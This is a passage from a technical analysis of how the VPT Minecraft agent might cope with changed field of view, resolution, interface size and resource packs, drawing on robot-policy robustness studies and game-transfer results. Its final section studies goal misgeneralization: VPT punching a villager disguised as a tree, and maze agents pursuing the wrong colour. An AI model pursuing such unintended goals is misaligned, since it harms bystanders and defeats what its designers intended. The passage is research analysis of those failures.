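where $f$ is the vertical field of view, $W/H$ is the picture's width divided by its height, and $x$ runs from 0 at the centre of the screen to 1 at the right edge. Minecraft's setting is the vertical angle, so VPT trained with $f = 70°$ and $W/H = 16/9$. A target 20° to the right then sits at $x = 0.29$. With a 90° view, it sits at $x = 0.20$.

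A given mouse movement still turns the player by the same number of degrees. But a policy calibrated to a 70° field of view will respond to a target at $x = 0.20$ by turning about 14°, which was the right turn for that position at 70°. The next frame shows the target nearer the centre, and the policy turns again to correct the remaining error. The table shows the first turn towards the same target at several settings that Minecraft allows.

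| Field of view | Position on screen | First turn | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.76 | 44° | 24° too far |
| 50° | 0.44 | 29° | 9° too far |
| 70° | 0.29 | 20° | none |
| 90° | 0.20 | 14° | 6° short |
| 110° | 0.14 | 10° | 10° short |

When the error is small, each correction leaves a fixed fraction of it,

$$1 - \frac{\tan 35°}{\tan(f/2)}.$$

At a 90° field of view, the fraction of the error left after each correction is about 0.3, so three corrections remove 97% of the error. At 50° the fraction is about −0.5, which means that each correction overshoots by half the previous error, and the aim swings back and forth but soon settles. Below about 39° the fraction passes −1, so each correction overshoots by more than the previous error and the aim never settles. At 30°, an error of 5° would keep growing until the target left the screen on the seventh correction.

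Chopping trees doesn't need very accurate aim. The face of a block three blocks away spans about 19°, so a player can aim 9° off its centre and still hit it. VPT's first turn would bring the trunk under the crosshair with a 90° view, but it would need two turns with a 110° view.

A different field of view could make it harder for VPT to judge distance. A 90° view makes things near the centre of the screen look 30% smaller, as if they were 1.4 times as far away. This might only make VPT walk closer to a tree than it needs to, but it would also leave fewer pixels for recognising ore. A block ten blocks away would cover about 4 by 6 pixels of VPT's input instead of 5 by 9. A 50° view makes a tree six blocks away look four blocks away. Players in survival mode can reach only about 4.5 blocks, so VPT might stop too far away and punch the air.

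### What this model leaves out

VPT can't make a 14° turn in one step, because it has to choose from 11 mouse movements on each axis. The default settings in MineStudio's *Simulator API Documentation* also produce 11 choices, which work out at 0, 0.6, 1.6, 3.2, 5.8 and 10 degrees in either direction. With these choices, a 20° turn takes at least two steps even at the normal field of view. A policy that turns in small steps gets a new image after each one, so a wide view would probably make its turns slower rather than send it in the wrong direction. At 20 steps a second, the delay would hardly matter when aiming at a tree, but it might when aiming at a zombie walking across the screen, since under the simple model the policy's aim would lag 43% further behind at a 90° field of view than at 70°.

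The model also leaves out VPT's memory of recent frames. These frames show how far the scene moved after each turn, and a policy could use them to work out that its turns were falling short. But VPT receives only the images, not a record of the mouse movements it made. It also had little need to learn this kind of adjustment in training, especially during the diamond-mining agent's long practice at a fixed 70° field of view.

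Web videos probably didn't teach the policy the right turns for other fields of view either, because the IDM would have underestimated the turns in wide-angle footage. If a player with a 90° view turns 20° to face a tree, the tree slides from $x = 0.20$ to the centre, which the IDM would label as a 14° turn. The policy learns the same 14° turn for a tree at $x = 0.20$ from 70° videos, so wide-angle footage would help it recognise smaller trees but wouldn't correct its turns.

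One exception is that Minecraft briefly widens the view when the player sprints, by default from 70° to about 80°. (*Initial Environment Configuration*, the documentation of another Minecraft simulator, lists an option that turns such effects off.) OpenAI's contractors presumably sprinted while the recorder saved their true mouse movements, so the IDM had some chance to learn that the same turn can move the scene by different amounts. VPT should therefore cope well with 80°, but its response to 110° is much harder to predict.

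### Changing the window

The software shrinks every frame to 128×128 before VPT sees it, so drawing the game at a higher resolution doesn't give VPT a sharper picture. If the window keeps its proportions, the open world should look almost the same to VPT at 1280×720 as at 640×360.

The starting resolution could still matter, because the details that survive depend on how the software shrinks the image. MineStudio uses a linear method from the image library OpenCV, which calculates each new pixel from its nearest neighbours in the original and ignores the rest. When this method reduces a width of 640 pixels to 128, it keeps one column in every five, so a thin vertical line disappears unless it falls on one of those columns. A different method or starting resolution would keep different details. This may be why CraftJarvis found it so important to use the same method in training and in play.

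A window with different proportions causes a bigger problem. VPT's input is always square, so a 4:3 window is squeezed less horizontally than a 16:9 one, and everything looks wider to the policy. In the formula, $W/H$ falls from 1.78 to 1.33, and the target at 20° moves out to $x = 0.39$. VPT would turn 26° towards it instead of 20°. Its vertical aim would be as good as before. On an ultra-wide monitor, its sideways turns would fall short.

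### How many pixels does an inventory slot get?

Menus are where resolution matters most, because they are only just legible at 128×128. A slot in Minecraft's inventory is 18 pixels square at interface size 1, including a 16-pixel icon, and twice that at size 2. Shrinking a 640×360 frame divides widths by 5 and heights by about 2.8:

| Interface size, drawn at 640×360 | Slot on screen | Slot in VPT's input | Icon in VPT's input |
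|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 × 18 | 3.6 × 6.4 | 3.2 × 5.7 |
| 2 | 36 × 36 | 7.2 × 12.8 | 6.4 × 11.4 |

The menus in OpenAI's test game were probably as small as those in the first row, although *Video PreTraining (VPT)* gives the interface size as 2, which suggests the second. The contractors played at size 2 in a window 1,280 pixels wide, and the recorder then halved the width of the picture to 640. This made their slots 18 pixels wide, the same as at size 1 in a 640-pixel-wide window. OpenAI wanted the test game to match these recordings as closely as possible, and size 2 at 640×360 would have made its menus twice as large as the recorded ones.

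Minecraft's own limit on the setting also suggests that the interface may have been smaller than stated. Mojira's *MC 298147*, a report on the game's bug tracker, describes a small window that offers only sizes 1, 2 and automatic, while full screen offers up to 4. The game normally requires a window to have room for at least 320 by 240 interface pixels. A 640×360 window meets that requirement only at size 1, because size 2 would leave a height of 180. If OpenAI kept this limit in its modified game, asking for size 2 would have produced size 1. VPT would then be identifying items from icons that cover about 3 by 6 pixels of its input, half the width and height that the stated setting implies.

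Web videos probably contained a range of menu sizes. In a full-screen video 1,920 pixels wide, interface sizes 2, 3 and 4 give slots 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8 pixels wide once the video is shrunk for VPT. VPT may therefore handle slightly larger or smaller menus fairly well. A 1280×720 window with the interface left at size 1 would be much worse, because each slot would shrink to 1.8 by 3.2 pixels. Shrinking OpenAI's usual frames to 64×64 would make slots equally small, well below the size at which OpenAI found the menus legible.

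### Why crafting should fail before walking

A larger interface doesn't affect VPT's aim in the way a wider field of view does, because moving the cursor a given distance across the screen still takes the same mouse movement. When a menu is open, the image shows both the cursor and the slots, so a policy that steers by the visible gap between them could adapt, but one that had learned a fixed movement for "one slot to the right" would miss.

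A different window resolution can also change the cursor's speed. If the game moves the cursor by the same number of pixels in a window twice as wide, VPT's first movement crosses only half as much of the picture. OpenAI had a similar fault while recording human play, and the release notes for its recorder list a fix for mouse scaling on Mac computers when a menu was open.

Crafting leaves much less room for error than walking does. A player who turns slightly too far on the way to a forest still gets there, but dropping an item one cell away from where it belongs can spoil the recipe. Crafting targets are also smaller. An inventory slot is probably less than 4 pixels wide in VPT's input, while the trunk of a tree three blocks away is about 17.

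OpenAI's early experiments support this, because VPT crafted better when it could choose small mouse movements more finely than large ones. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* explains that crafting and smelting require fine mouse control, while mining and getting around can work with coarser movements. A change that makes the cursor slightly inaccurate should therefore first reduce the number of crafting tables and tools the agent makes, while it still explores and collects logs much as before.

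### Running the released agent with other settings

OpenAI's command for running VPT takes only a model file and a weights file, so a tester would have to change the field of view, resolution or interface size in the code that sets up the game. That code may also check the display settings and stop if they differ from the expected values, in which case the tester would need to remove the check. The check would be separate from the network, so removing it wouldn't affect what the network can do.

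A tester should also save the images that reach the network. If the game limits the interface size without warning, a run labelled "size 2" could be identical to one labelled "size 1", and the agent would wrongly appear unaffected by the change in size.

### Robots with a moved camera

There appear to be no published results for VPT with a different field of view, but researchers have often tested robot policies with a moved camera. These policies face a similar problem because they learn by imitation which arm movement goes with each position in the image, and moving the camera changes which movement is correct for each position.

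*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies in a simulator where a robot arm moves household objects. It varied one thing at a time, including the camera, the lighting, and the textures of the room and table. The camera changes included moving the camera up to twice as far away, swinging it around the scene, and tilting it by 2° to 10°. The table shows success rates for five of the policies, in per cent.

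| Policy | Original scene | New camera view | New background textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 92.5 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 80.0 | 59.1 |

All ten policies did worse with a new camera view than with new textures. The average loss was 62 percentage points for the camera and 23 for textures.

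Newer policies have the same weakness, even when they handle other visual changes well. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had the best score in its comparison on noisy images, 88.1%, but scored only 9.8% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the best overall score among the policies it compares, 87.8%. Its policy succeeded 94.1% of the time with new backgrounds but 60.9% with new camera views, where it was 14.9 points behind the best competitor. Apparently, a policy can recognise objects in a degraded or redecorated picture and still fail to reach them from a new angle.

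These robot tests do not show that a wider field of view would hurt VPT more than a resource pack would. Their new textures covered walls, floors and tables, not the objects the robot had to pick up, whereas a resource pack changes the blocks VPT has to find. The camera changes were also more severe than any that Minecraft's field-of-view slider can make, because moving a camera around a table hides some surfaces and reveals others. The mildest comparable change was moving the camera away. Doubling the distance makes objects look about half as large, as would widening Minecraft's view from 70° to 109°, but the published scores combine this with the other camera changes. Fei and colleagues also say they varied field of view, although their detailed list covers only distance, position and orientation.

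VPT has another advantage over these robots because its camera moves with it. Every turn brings the target nearer the centre of the screen or further from it, so the image shows whether the turn helped. The nearest equivalent on a robot is a camera on the wrist, and OpenVLA-OFT did far better under camera changes with one than without (59.7% against 16.8%). In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, and three policies still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time using the wrist view. But the comparison overstates VPT's advantage in one respect, because the wrist camera still gave a normal picture in the robot tests, whereas a new field of view would change all of VPT's only view.

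*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist camera during both training and testing so that the policy can't use it to avoid the problem.

How a policy expresses its movements may also matter. Many robot policies use directions fixed to the room, and the same reach can look completely different when the camera moves. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that works out a local set of directions from what it observes and expresses its movements in those. It scored highest in the paper's comparison on new camera views, at 69.7%, but still did much better under new lighting, at 98.3%. VPT's mouse movements are already relative to its own view, which is a reason to expect slower, clumsier play at a 90° or 110° field of view rather than the near-total failure of some of the robots.

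Training on varied views can largely fix the problem. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its success rate with new camera views from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same process generated the training scenes and the tests, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle kinds of change that weren't in its training data.

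Something similar should be possible in Minecraft, perhaps without rendering new images. Cropping a picture to its middle two-thirds and enlarging it has the same effect on the scene as narrowing the view from 70° to 50°. OpenAI's contractor recordings include the true mouse movements, so a policy trained on cropped versions could learn the correct turn for each view. The crop would also cut off the hearts and the item bar, which a trainer would have to paste back.

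Players often change several settings at once, and the effects may not add up. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes together, it generally did worse than expected from its results with each change alone. In Minecraft, a wide field of view makes ore look smaller, and an unfamiliar resource pack changes the flecks that identify it. VPT might cope with either change alone but fail to recognize diamonds when both are present.

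## Do policies trained in Minecraft work in worlds that look different?

Some policies trained in Minecraft have found marked objects in other games and in a real office without further training, so they can work in worlds that look different, at least on simple tasks. These results may not carry over to agents facing a new resource pack, even though that seems easier, because the policies generally had an image encoder trained on much more than Minecraft and rarely had to tell one texture from another.

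### ROCKET-3 in other games and on a robot

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues tested a Minecraft policy, ROCKET-3, in worlds that look very different from Minecraft. Each instruction to the policy consists of a picture of the target from another viewpoint, with the target outlined, and a type of interaction such as approaching, breaking or hunting. If the target is out of sight at the start, the policy must infer its location from landmarks that appear in both views.

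The team started with ROCKET-2, a policy with 300 million weights trained to imitate recorded play, and trained it further on about 100,000 generated Minecraft tasks. For each task, their software put the player in a random landscape, picked an object, captured an image of it from a random angle, then moved the player away, up to about 60 blocks for the hardest tasks. The policy earned a reward only if it completed the task. As with VPT, a KL term kept the policy close to the original, and without that term its performance collapsed late in training.

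The average success rate in Minecraft rose from 7% to 28%, and the rate for archery rose from less than 1% to 28%. The team gave STEVE-1 the same kind of training, but its success rate stayed near zero. They argue that written instructions give little guidance when the target is distant or hidden.

Cai and colleagues then ran the policy in three unfamiliar worlds, before and after the reinforcement learning. In DMLab, a 3D game platform built for AI research, it had 300 steps to collect fruit. In a realistic scene made with the Unreal game engine, it had to find an injured person and carry them to a stretcher, earning half the reward for each part. Reinforcement learning in Minecraft significantly raised the reward in both worlds.

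The third world was an office, where the policy drove a wheeled robot towards a yellow ball. When a simple turn was enough to bring the ball into view, both versions succeeded reliably. When a cardboard box hid the ball and the robot had to drive around it, ROCKET-2 succeeded in 3 of 12 trials (25%) and ROCKET-3 in 8 of 12 (67%). This difference of about 42 percentage points is evidently the gain of "up to 41%" that the paper reports. With only 12 trials each, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 10% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

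The robot's behaviour suggests that most of the gain came from better navigation. ROCKET-2 often got stuck turning on the spot, while ROCKET-3 found its way around the box from either side and, in three trials, recovered after setting off in the wrong direction. The easier trials indicate that ROCKET-2 could already recognise the ball, although it had learned to act only in Minecraft.

### Why the ball was recognisable

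ROCKET-3's image encoder, DINO, learned from ordinary photographs, and the team kept it frozen throughout training. The layers after it learned only from Minecraft, but they worked with DINO's features, which also describe offices and balls. Cai and colleagues credit DINO with whatever ability ROCKET-2 had in unfamiliar worlds. VPT lacks this advantage because its image stage learned only from Minecraft.

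The goal picture also made recognition easier, because it came from the same world as the policy's own view. If $f'$ is the new world's drawing function, $s_g$ the state shown in the goal picture and $m$ the target's outline, the two policies work from different information:

$$\text{ROCKET-3: } \pi\big(a_t \mid f'(s_1),\dots,f'(s_t),\; f'(s_g),\, m\big) \qquad \text{VPT: } \pi\big(a_t \mid f'(s_1),\dots,f'(s_t)\big)$$

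ROCKET-3 has to find the part of its view that matches the marked part of the picture, which it can do without having learned what a ball is. VPT has to rely on what it learned in training about how trees look, because its input includes no example of the new version.

If a resource pack changed Minecraft's textures, ROCKET-3 would probably do fairly well as long as its goal pictures used the same pack. Goal pictures with the ordinary textures would be a much harder test, because the target would no longer look like its picture. The team's closest test used phone pictures as goals for a robot. The lighting and camera settings differed from the robot's, but this didn't hurt performance.

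Cai and colleagues also matched Minecraft's controls to those of each world by hand. "Forward" moved the robot 10 centimetres, "attack" sounded a beeper, and each sideways turn in DMLab was the policy's output multiplied by 4.75. Jumping did nothing in any of the three worlds. They found that the results didn't depend much on these choices. A resource pack would require no such adjustments, but a player using one would still have to craft items through a menu, and none of these tasks involved a menu.

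The robot also wasn't clearly a test of a wider field of view. Its camera covered 110 degrees, but Minecraft's vertical setting of 70 degrees shows about 102 degrees horizontally on a 16:9 screen. If the robot's 110 degrees was also a horizontal angle, the two views were nearly the same width.

### The "visual texture gap"

The robot sometimes hit obstacles and often failed to reach targets further away. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to a "visual texture gap" between Minecraft and reality. Two tests with a basketball more than 10 metres straight ahead illustrate this best. In a bright hallway with white walls and a white marble floor, the robot alternated between short moves forward and full spins on the spot. In an office corridor with textured grey carpet, it explored in a more focused way, though it still rarely drove straight.

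The team suspects that the hallway looked too different from anything in training. Another possible explanation is that the hallway had too little texture. A policy that finds its way by matching landmarks between two pictures can find few landmarks among blank white walls, even familiar ones. The DMLab results fit this explanation, since the team says the policy got lost there because different places looked so alike. A resource pack that gives every block a new but distinct texture wouldn't cause that problem.

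Other failures had little to do with textures. The robot's camera sat much lower than a Minecraft player's eyes, so the floor often filled much of the picture, and real collisions didn't behave like Minecraft's. In the Unreal scene, the policy couldn't open doors, which the team says it hadn't learned to do in Minecraft. In DMLab, ROCKET-2 failed mainly because it couldn't aim accurately enough to shoot the fruit.

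### Dreamer 4 in the Nether and the End

Minecraft contains places that look very different from one another. Most play happens in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Players can also visit the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. Hafner and colleagues used these places to test how well Dreamer 4's world model predicts the effects of actions in unfamiliar surroundings.

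They trained the model on video from all three places but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. They then showed it 320 frames from the Nether or the End and had it predict the next 16, given the player's actions. Two standard measures compared its predictions with the real video: PSNR, which is based on differences between individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and contrast. The team placed each score $q$ on a scale between a model trained with no actions and one trained with all of them:

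$$\frac{q - q_{\text{none}}}{q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{none}}}$$

The model reached 76% on this scale for PSNR and 80% for SSIM. It had evidently learned how moving the mouse changes the view in general, not just in scenes with grass and trees.

But the unlabelled training video included the Nether and the End. In an earlier experiment, a model that Hafner and colleagues trained on the Overworld alone made poor predictions from Nether images. This suggests that video of people playing with a resource pack could be useful even without action labels, which would avoid VPT's reliance on an IDM trained only on ordinary textures. The results don't suggest that a model could work with a pack missing from its training video.

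The test also measured predictions rather than how well a policy plays. A policy could accurately predict how the Nether will move across the screen when the player turns and still fail to choose the right red block to mine.

### Agents that learned from other games

Several teams have done the reverse and tested agents in Minecraft after training them on other games. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned Google's general-purpose model Gemini mostly on recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, none of which was Minecraft. The agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team tested it on 50 kinds of MineDojo task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, with 15 starting situations for each.

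SIMA 2 had some success at 26 of the 50 tasks. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, managed only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The SIMA Team suspects that SIMA 1 did badly partly because Minecraft looks so abstract and partly because the agent hadn't learned how the game works.

Minecraft's look wasn't really new to SIMA 2, since Gemini already had a lot of information about the game. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, was a cleaner test. SIMA 1 had encountered campfires in other games but struggled to find one in ASKA. SIMA 2 wrote that something in the distance might be a campfire and went to check. A resource pack similarly requires an agent to recognise a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar style.

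A pretrained image encoder isn't enough to guarantee that a policy will work in worlds that look different, because SIMA 1 had one too. SIMA 1's and ROCKET-3's results may differ partly because they received their goals in different forms. SIMA 1 was told in words to find a campfire, so it had to recognize what a campfire looked like in the new game, whereas ROCKET-3 was given a picture of its target. Broad knowledge isn't enough either. Without training in how to act in SIMA 2's training games, the version of Gemini that SIMA 2 was built from succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in them.

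Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lumine*, report the longest tests in unseen games. They trained an existing vision-language model on about 1,900 hours of human play from a single game, Genshin Impact, which has the look of an animated film. They then ran it in three other games with no further training:

| Unseen game | How it differs from Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
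| Wuthering Waves | Similar play, distinctive art style | First two missions in 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Turn-based fights, no jumping | First chapter in 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, much harder fights | Couldn't complete longer tasks | Not given |

Small visual differences still caused mistakes. In Wuthering Waves, the art style sometimes led Lumine to misread an on-screen "F" prompt as "E", so it used a combat skill instead of interacting with something, which could stop its progress. In Black Myth: Wukong, the health bar and other indicators disappear during exploration, and Lumine mistook the realistic scenery for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

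*Game-TARS* gives a different kind of evidence, because its training included Minecraft. In Minecraft with its usual appearance, adding training data from other games raised the agent's success rate from 42% to 65%, and adding other material, such as image captions and records of computer use, raised it to 72%. The agent also played four web games it had never seen, and in two of them its best of five attempts beat the best score of new human players.

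Two projects extend this work to new games. *3A-VLA* (2026) trained an agent on the shooting game Game for Peace and tested its fighting in six other games, including Minecraft. Its skills transferred without further training, but a trial counted as a success if the agent landed a single blow, so the result is weak evidence of how well it plays those games as a whole. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used a method much closer to VPT's, behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of web video, though the video came from more than 1,000 games. They tested the agent on games left out of its original training only after fine-tuning it on those games. Starting from the pretrained agent rather than from scratch improved success by an average of 10% in one game and 25% in another. In the second game, it helped much more with fighting (52%) than with tasks specific to that game (5%).

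### What this implies for a resource pack

Success in another world is weak evidence that a policy could handle a resource pack, because the tasks depend on different visual cues. A yellow ball differs from an office floor in shape and colour, while iron ore differs from stone only in its flecks. *3A-VLA* trained a shooting-game agent to sort what was on screen into five categories (person, vehicle, cover, item and other) as well as to choose actions. This deliberately discourages attention to texture, which suits a shooting game because a wall provides cover whatever it is made of. In Minecraft, the same training would teach an agent to group diamond ore with the stone around it.

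The successful agents had also seen far more varied images than VPT had. ROCKET-3 used DINO, SIMA 2 started from Gemini, and Lumine started from a model already trained on images and text. General-purpose models can manage some unfamiliar games without any game training. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 0.46 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.41 on five short tasks in an Unreal Engine 5 world. When an agent built on such a model does well in a new world, its success may come partly from the original model. *Game-TARS* describes VPT as usable only in Minecraft and hard to generalise to other games, but as background rather than as a test result.

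A new world is also less likely than a resource pack to contradict what a policy has learned. Nothing in an office looks like diamond ore, so ROCKET-3's experience of mining couldn't mislead it there. Lumine was misled more, because the new games resembled the one it was trained on. In Honkai: Star Rail, it kept trying to jump across gaps towards a marker, as it would have in Genshin Impact, and ran into an invisible wall. A resource pack that swaps textures could mislead VPT in a similar way.

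Failure in another world would be weak evidence that an agent would fail when only Minecraft's appearance changes. A resource pack leaves Minecraft's rules, controls, block shapes and menu layouts the same, and VPT learned to play with all of these from about 70,000 hours of video. It could fail in DMLab, where most of that experience is useless, and still chop down trees under a resource pack that only smooths their bark.

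## When does a visual mistake look like a different goal?

A policy that goes wrong under a resource pack might keep playing skilfully but attack the wrong blocks. It could be hard to tell whether it was pursuing a different goal or had failed to recognise its target. The same question arises when VPT kills villagers, which are peaceful computer-controlled characters, by sometimes punching them when they stand under trees. Jucys and colleagues, who discovered this behaviour, call it goal misgeneralization, but VPT may have been trying to collect wood and mistaken a villager for a tree trunk.

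### The villager under the leaves

The researchers knew that vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features. They first looked for this problem in ordinary villages, where VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves. The villagers quickly ran away, and VPT stopped attacking them.

They then built a scene that the villager couldn't leave. They replaced an oak's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, put four invisible barrier blocks around it, and left leaves and some logs overhead. VPT went for this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

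The team also tried two villager-trees at equal distances, one on each side. Over about 100 runs, VPT went to each about equally often. In several runs it ignored both and ran to real trees further away, and once it turned around and left.

One attempted fix blocked any attack that VPT gave a probability below 99%. In this preliminary experiment, the agent left the villager-tree alone and stopped swinging at the air as it ran. It still chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig down through grass, so it couldn't finish its task.

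STEVE-1, the version of VPT that follows instructions, makes similar mistakes. When Jucys and colleagues told it to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Lifshitz and colleagues found that when STEVE-1 was shown a video of someone punching a cow, it might punch the nearest animal instead. They relate this to goal misgeneralization and report that it became less common with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for a log, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched nothing.

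### A different goal or a mistaken identity?

Jucys and colleagues write both that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree and that it competently pursues an unintended goal. These descriptions are compatible under some definitions of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues introduce the concept with the example of an agent that might fail to recognise a coin in a new place and competently go to the wrong position.

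Their formal definition raises a different problem because it requires the agent to earn little reward. VPT's training rewarded collecting items and didn't penalize killing villagers. The punches waste only seconds of a task that takes minutes, and Jucys and colleagues don't report whether VPT then made fewer tools. If it killed the villager and then made a diamond pickaxe, it would have done what its training rewarded, and the killing would be a failure only by a standard that wasn't part of the training.

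The distinction still matters for fixing the behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of what its actions will do and another of what is rewarding. Improving the model of actions normally makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. Training VPT with sharper images should help if the problem is poor vision. But if VPT pursues anything that looks like a tree, sharper images might only mean that an imitation has to be more realistic to attract it.

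VPT has no separate model of reward that researchers could inspect. They have to look for situations in which a wood-seeker with poor vision would behave differently from an agent that pursues a tree-like appearance:

| Situation | If VPT seeks wood | If VPT pursues a tree-like appearance | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villager runs away | Stops, because trees don't move | Stops, because the villager no longer resembles a trunk under leaves | Stops |
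| The villager's face is plainly visible | Attacks less, if it can make out the face | Attacks as long as the clothes and leaves look right | No comparison reported |
| Punching yields no wood | Gives up once a log is overdue | Keeps punching | Both |
| VPT already has enough logs | Leaves the villager alone | Attacks anyway | Tested only without a villager |

VPT stops pursuing villagers that flee, which suggests that it isn't hunting villagers as such, but either explanation would account for this. Turning a villager around to hide its face would be a better test. At three blocks away, a villager's head covers about 8 by 18 pixels of VPT's input, enough to show a face but not much detail. If hiding the face made no difference, VPT might simply be unable to make it out, so a tester would first have to show that the network responds to faces in some other situation.

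The evidence is mixed on whether VPT reacts when it gets no wood. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs overhead. A log takes three seconds to break by hand, so an agent seeking wood might well give up at about that point. But VPT also looks up after breaking the lowest log of an ordinary tree, so it may just have been following its usual routine.

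In the episodes where the villager died, VPT kept punching for much longer. Minecraft protects a creature from further damage for half a second after each hit, so 20 punches take about 10 seconds. VPT's memory covers 6.4 seconds, which is long enough for it to detect that a log should already have broken. Its continued punching is evidence against the idea that it was seeking wood, though not decisive. In training, trunks broke if VPT kept hitting them, so training did little to teach it what to do when one didn't.

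After one attack on a villager-tree, VPT opened its inventory, which was empty. It normally opens its inventory after attacking a tree. It could have been checking for logs, or it could equally have been carrying out the next step in a learned sequence.

The best evidence that VPT seeks wood comes from a test without villagers. Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start, and in most episodes it used them and continued the task. An agent that simply pursued trees would have chopped one first. On the first try, VPT did drop the logs and go looking for trees, but the team ran more than 500 further episodes before seeing this again. Giving VPT logs and then showing it a villager-tree would combine the two tests.

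### Evidence from inside the network

The team also looked for signs that VPT's network distinguishes villagers from trees. A visualization of the features in its fifth convolutional layer shows no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, which supports the explanation that VPT confuses the two.

Other evidence suggests that the network responds differently to the villager and a real tree. It often gives attacking a real tree a probability above 99.99%, while the 99% threshold was enough to protect the villager. When a real tree and a villager-tree were both in view, a map of influential pixels showed slightly more weight on the real tree. But the threshold also stopped VPT from digging through grass, so a lower probability doesn't mean that VPT recognised a villager.

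In another experiment, the researchers recorded the activity of one layer when VPT faced a tree and when it faced an empty field. Adding three times the difference between the two recordings to that layer during play made VPT punch empty air. Subtracting it made VPT ignore a tree in front of it. Attacking seems to depend on an internal signal that trees normally produce, and a villager under leaves may produce some of the same signal. The experiment doesn't show whether that signal works more like a belief that wood is present or like a goal of hitting whatever produces it.

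### Separating colour from shape

Simple mazes allow cleaner tests because researchers can train an agent to reach an object, then make it choose between one object of the same colour and another of the same shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, so it seemed to have learned to pursue yellow things.

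*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a flaw in that test. The software shrinks each picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it was the only object visible in the smaller picture.

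They built a simpler version in which both objects were always visible. It used objects in pure colours and 5×5 mazes without dead ends. This cut training from about 40 hours per agent to 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes.

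The researchers measured competence separately from preference. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent takes about 96, so a short path indicates competence. To measure preference, the researchers counted how often the agent reached each object first. Even an agent heading straight for one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

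As in the original experiment, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. A few had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained competent in both tests.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this in the two relevant channels:

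| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. A red line appears only in the red channel, so an agent that relied on the green channel can't see it and goes to the yellow gem. A green line appears only in the green channel, so the same agent sees both the line and the gem and may choose by shape, while an agent that relied on the red channel sees only the gem and goes to it. A researcher who had tested only the red line would have concluded that the agents pursued yellow, and one who had tested only the green line might have concluded that many pursued lines.

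This explanation doesn't account for everything. Among 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds, a preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line. One agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which shows up in only one channel, and expected no such confusion. But about half of these agents chose a red gem over a yellow line, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

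### Why equally good agents rely on different cues

The maze agents illustrate underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. If $L(\pi)$ is the average loss of policy $\pi$ on such data, these are the policies in the set

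$$\Pi^* = \{\pi : L(\pi) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon\},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Training favours low loss, so it has no reason to prefer one member of the set to another. Arbitrary details such as the random seed can settle which one it produces.

In ordinary Minecraft, an oak trunk is brown, upright and under leaves. Policies that rely on different combinations of these features could chop trees equally well but respond differently to a villager or a resource pack.

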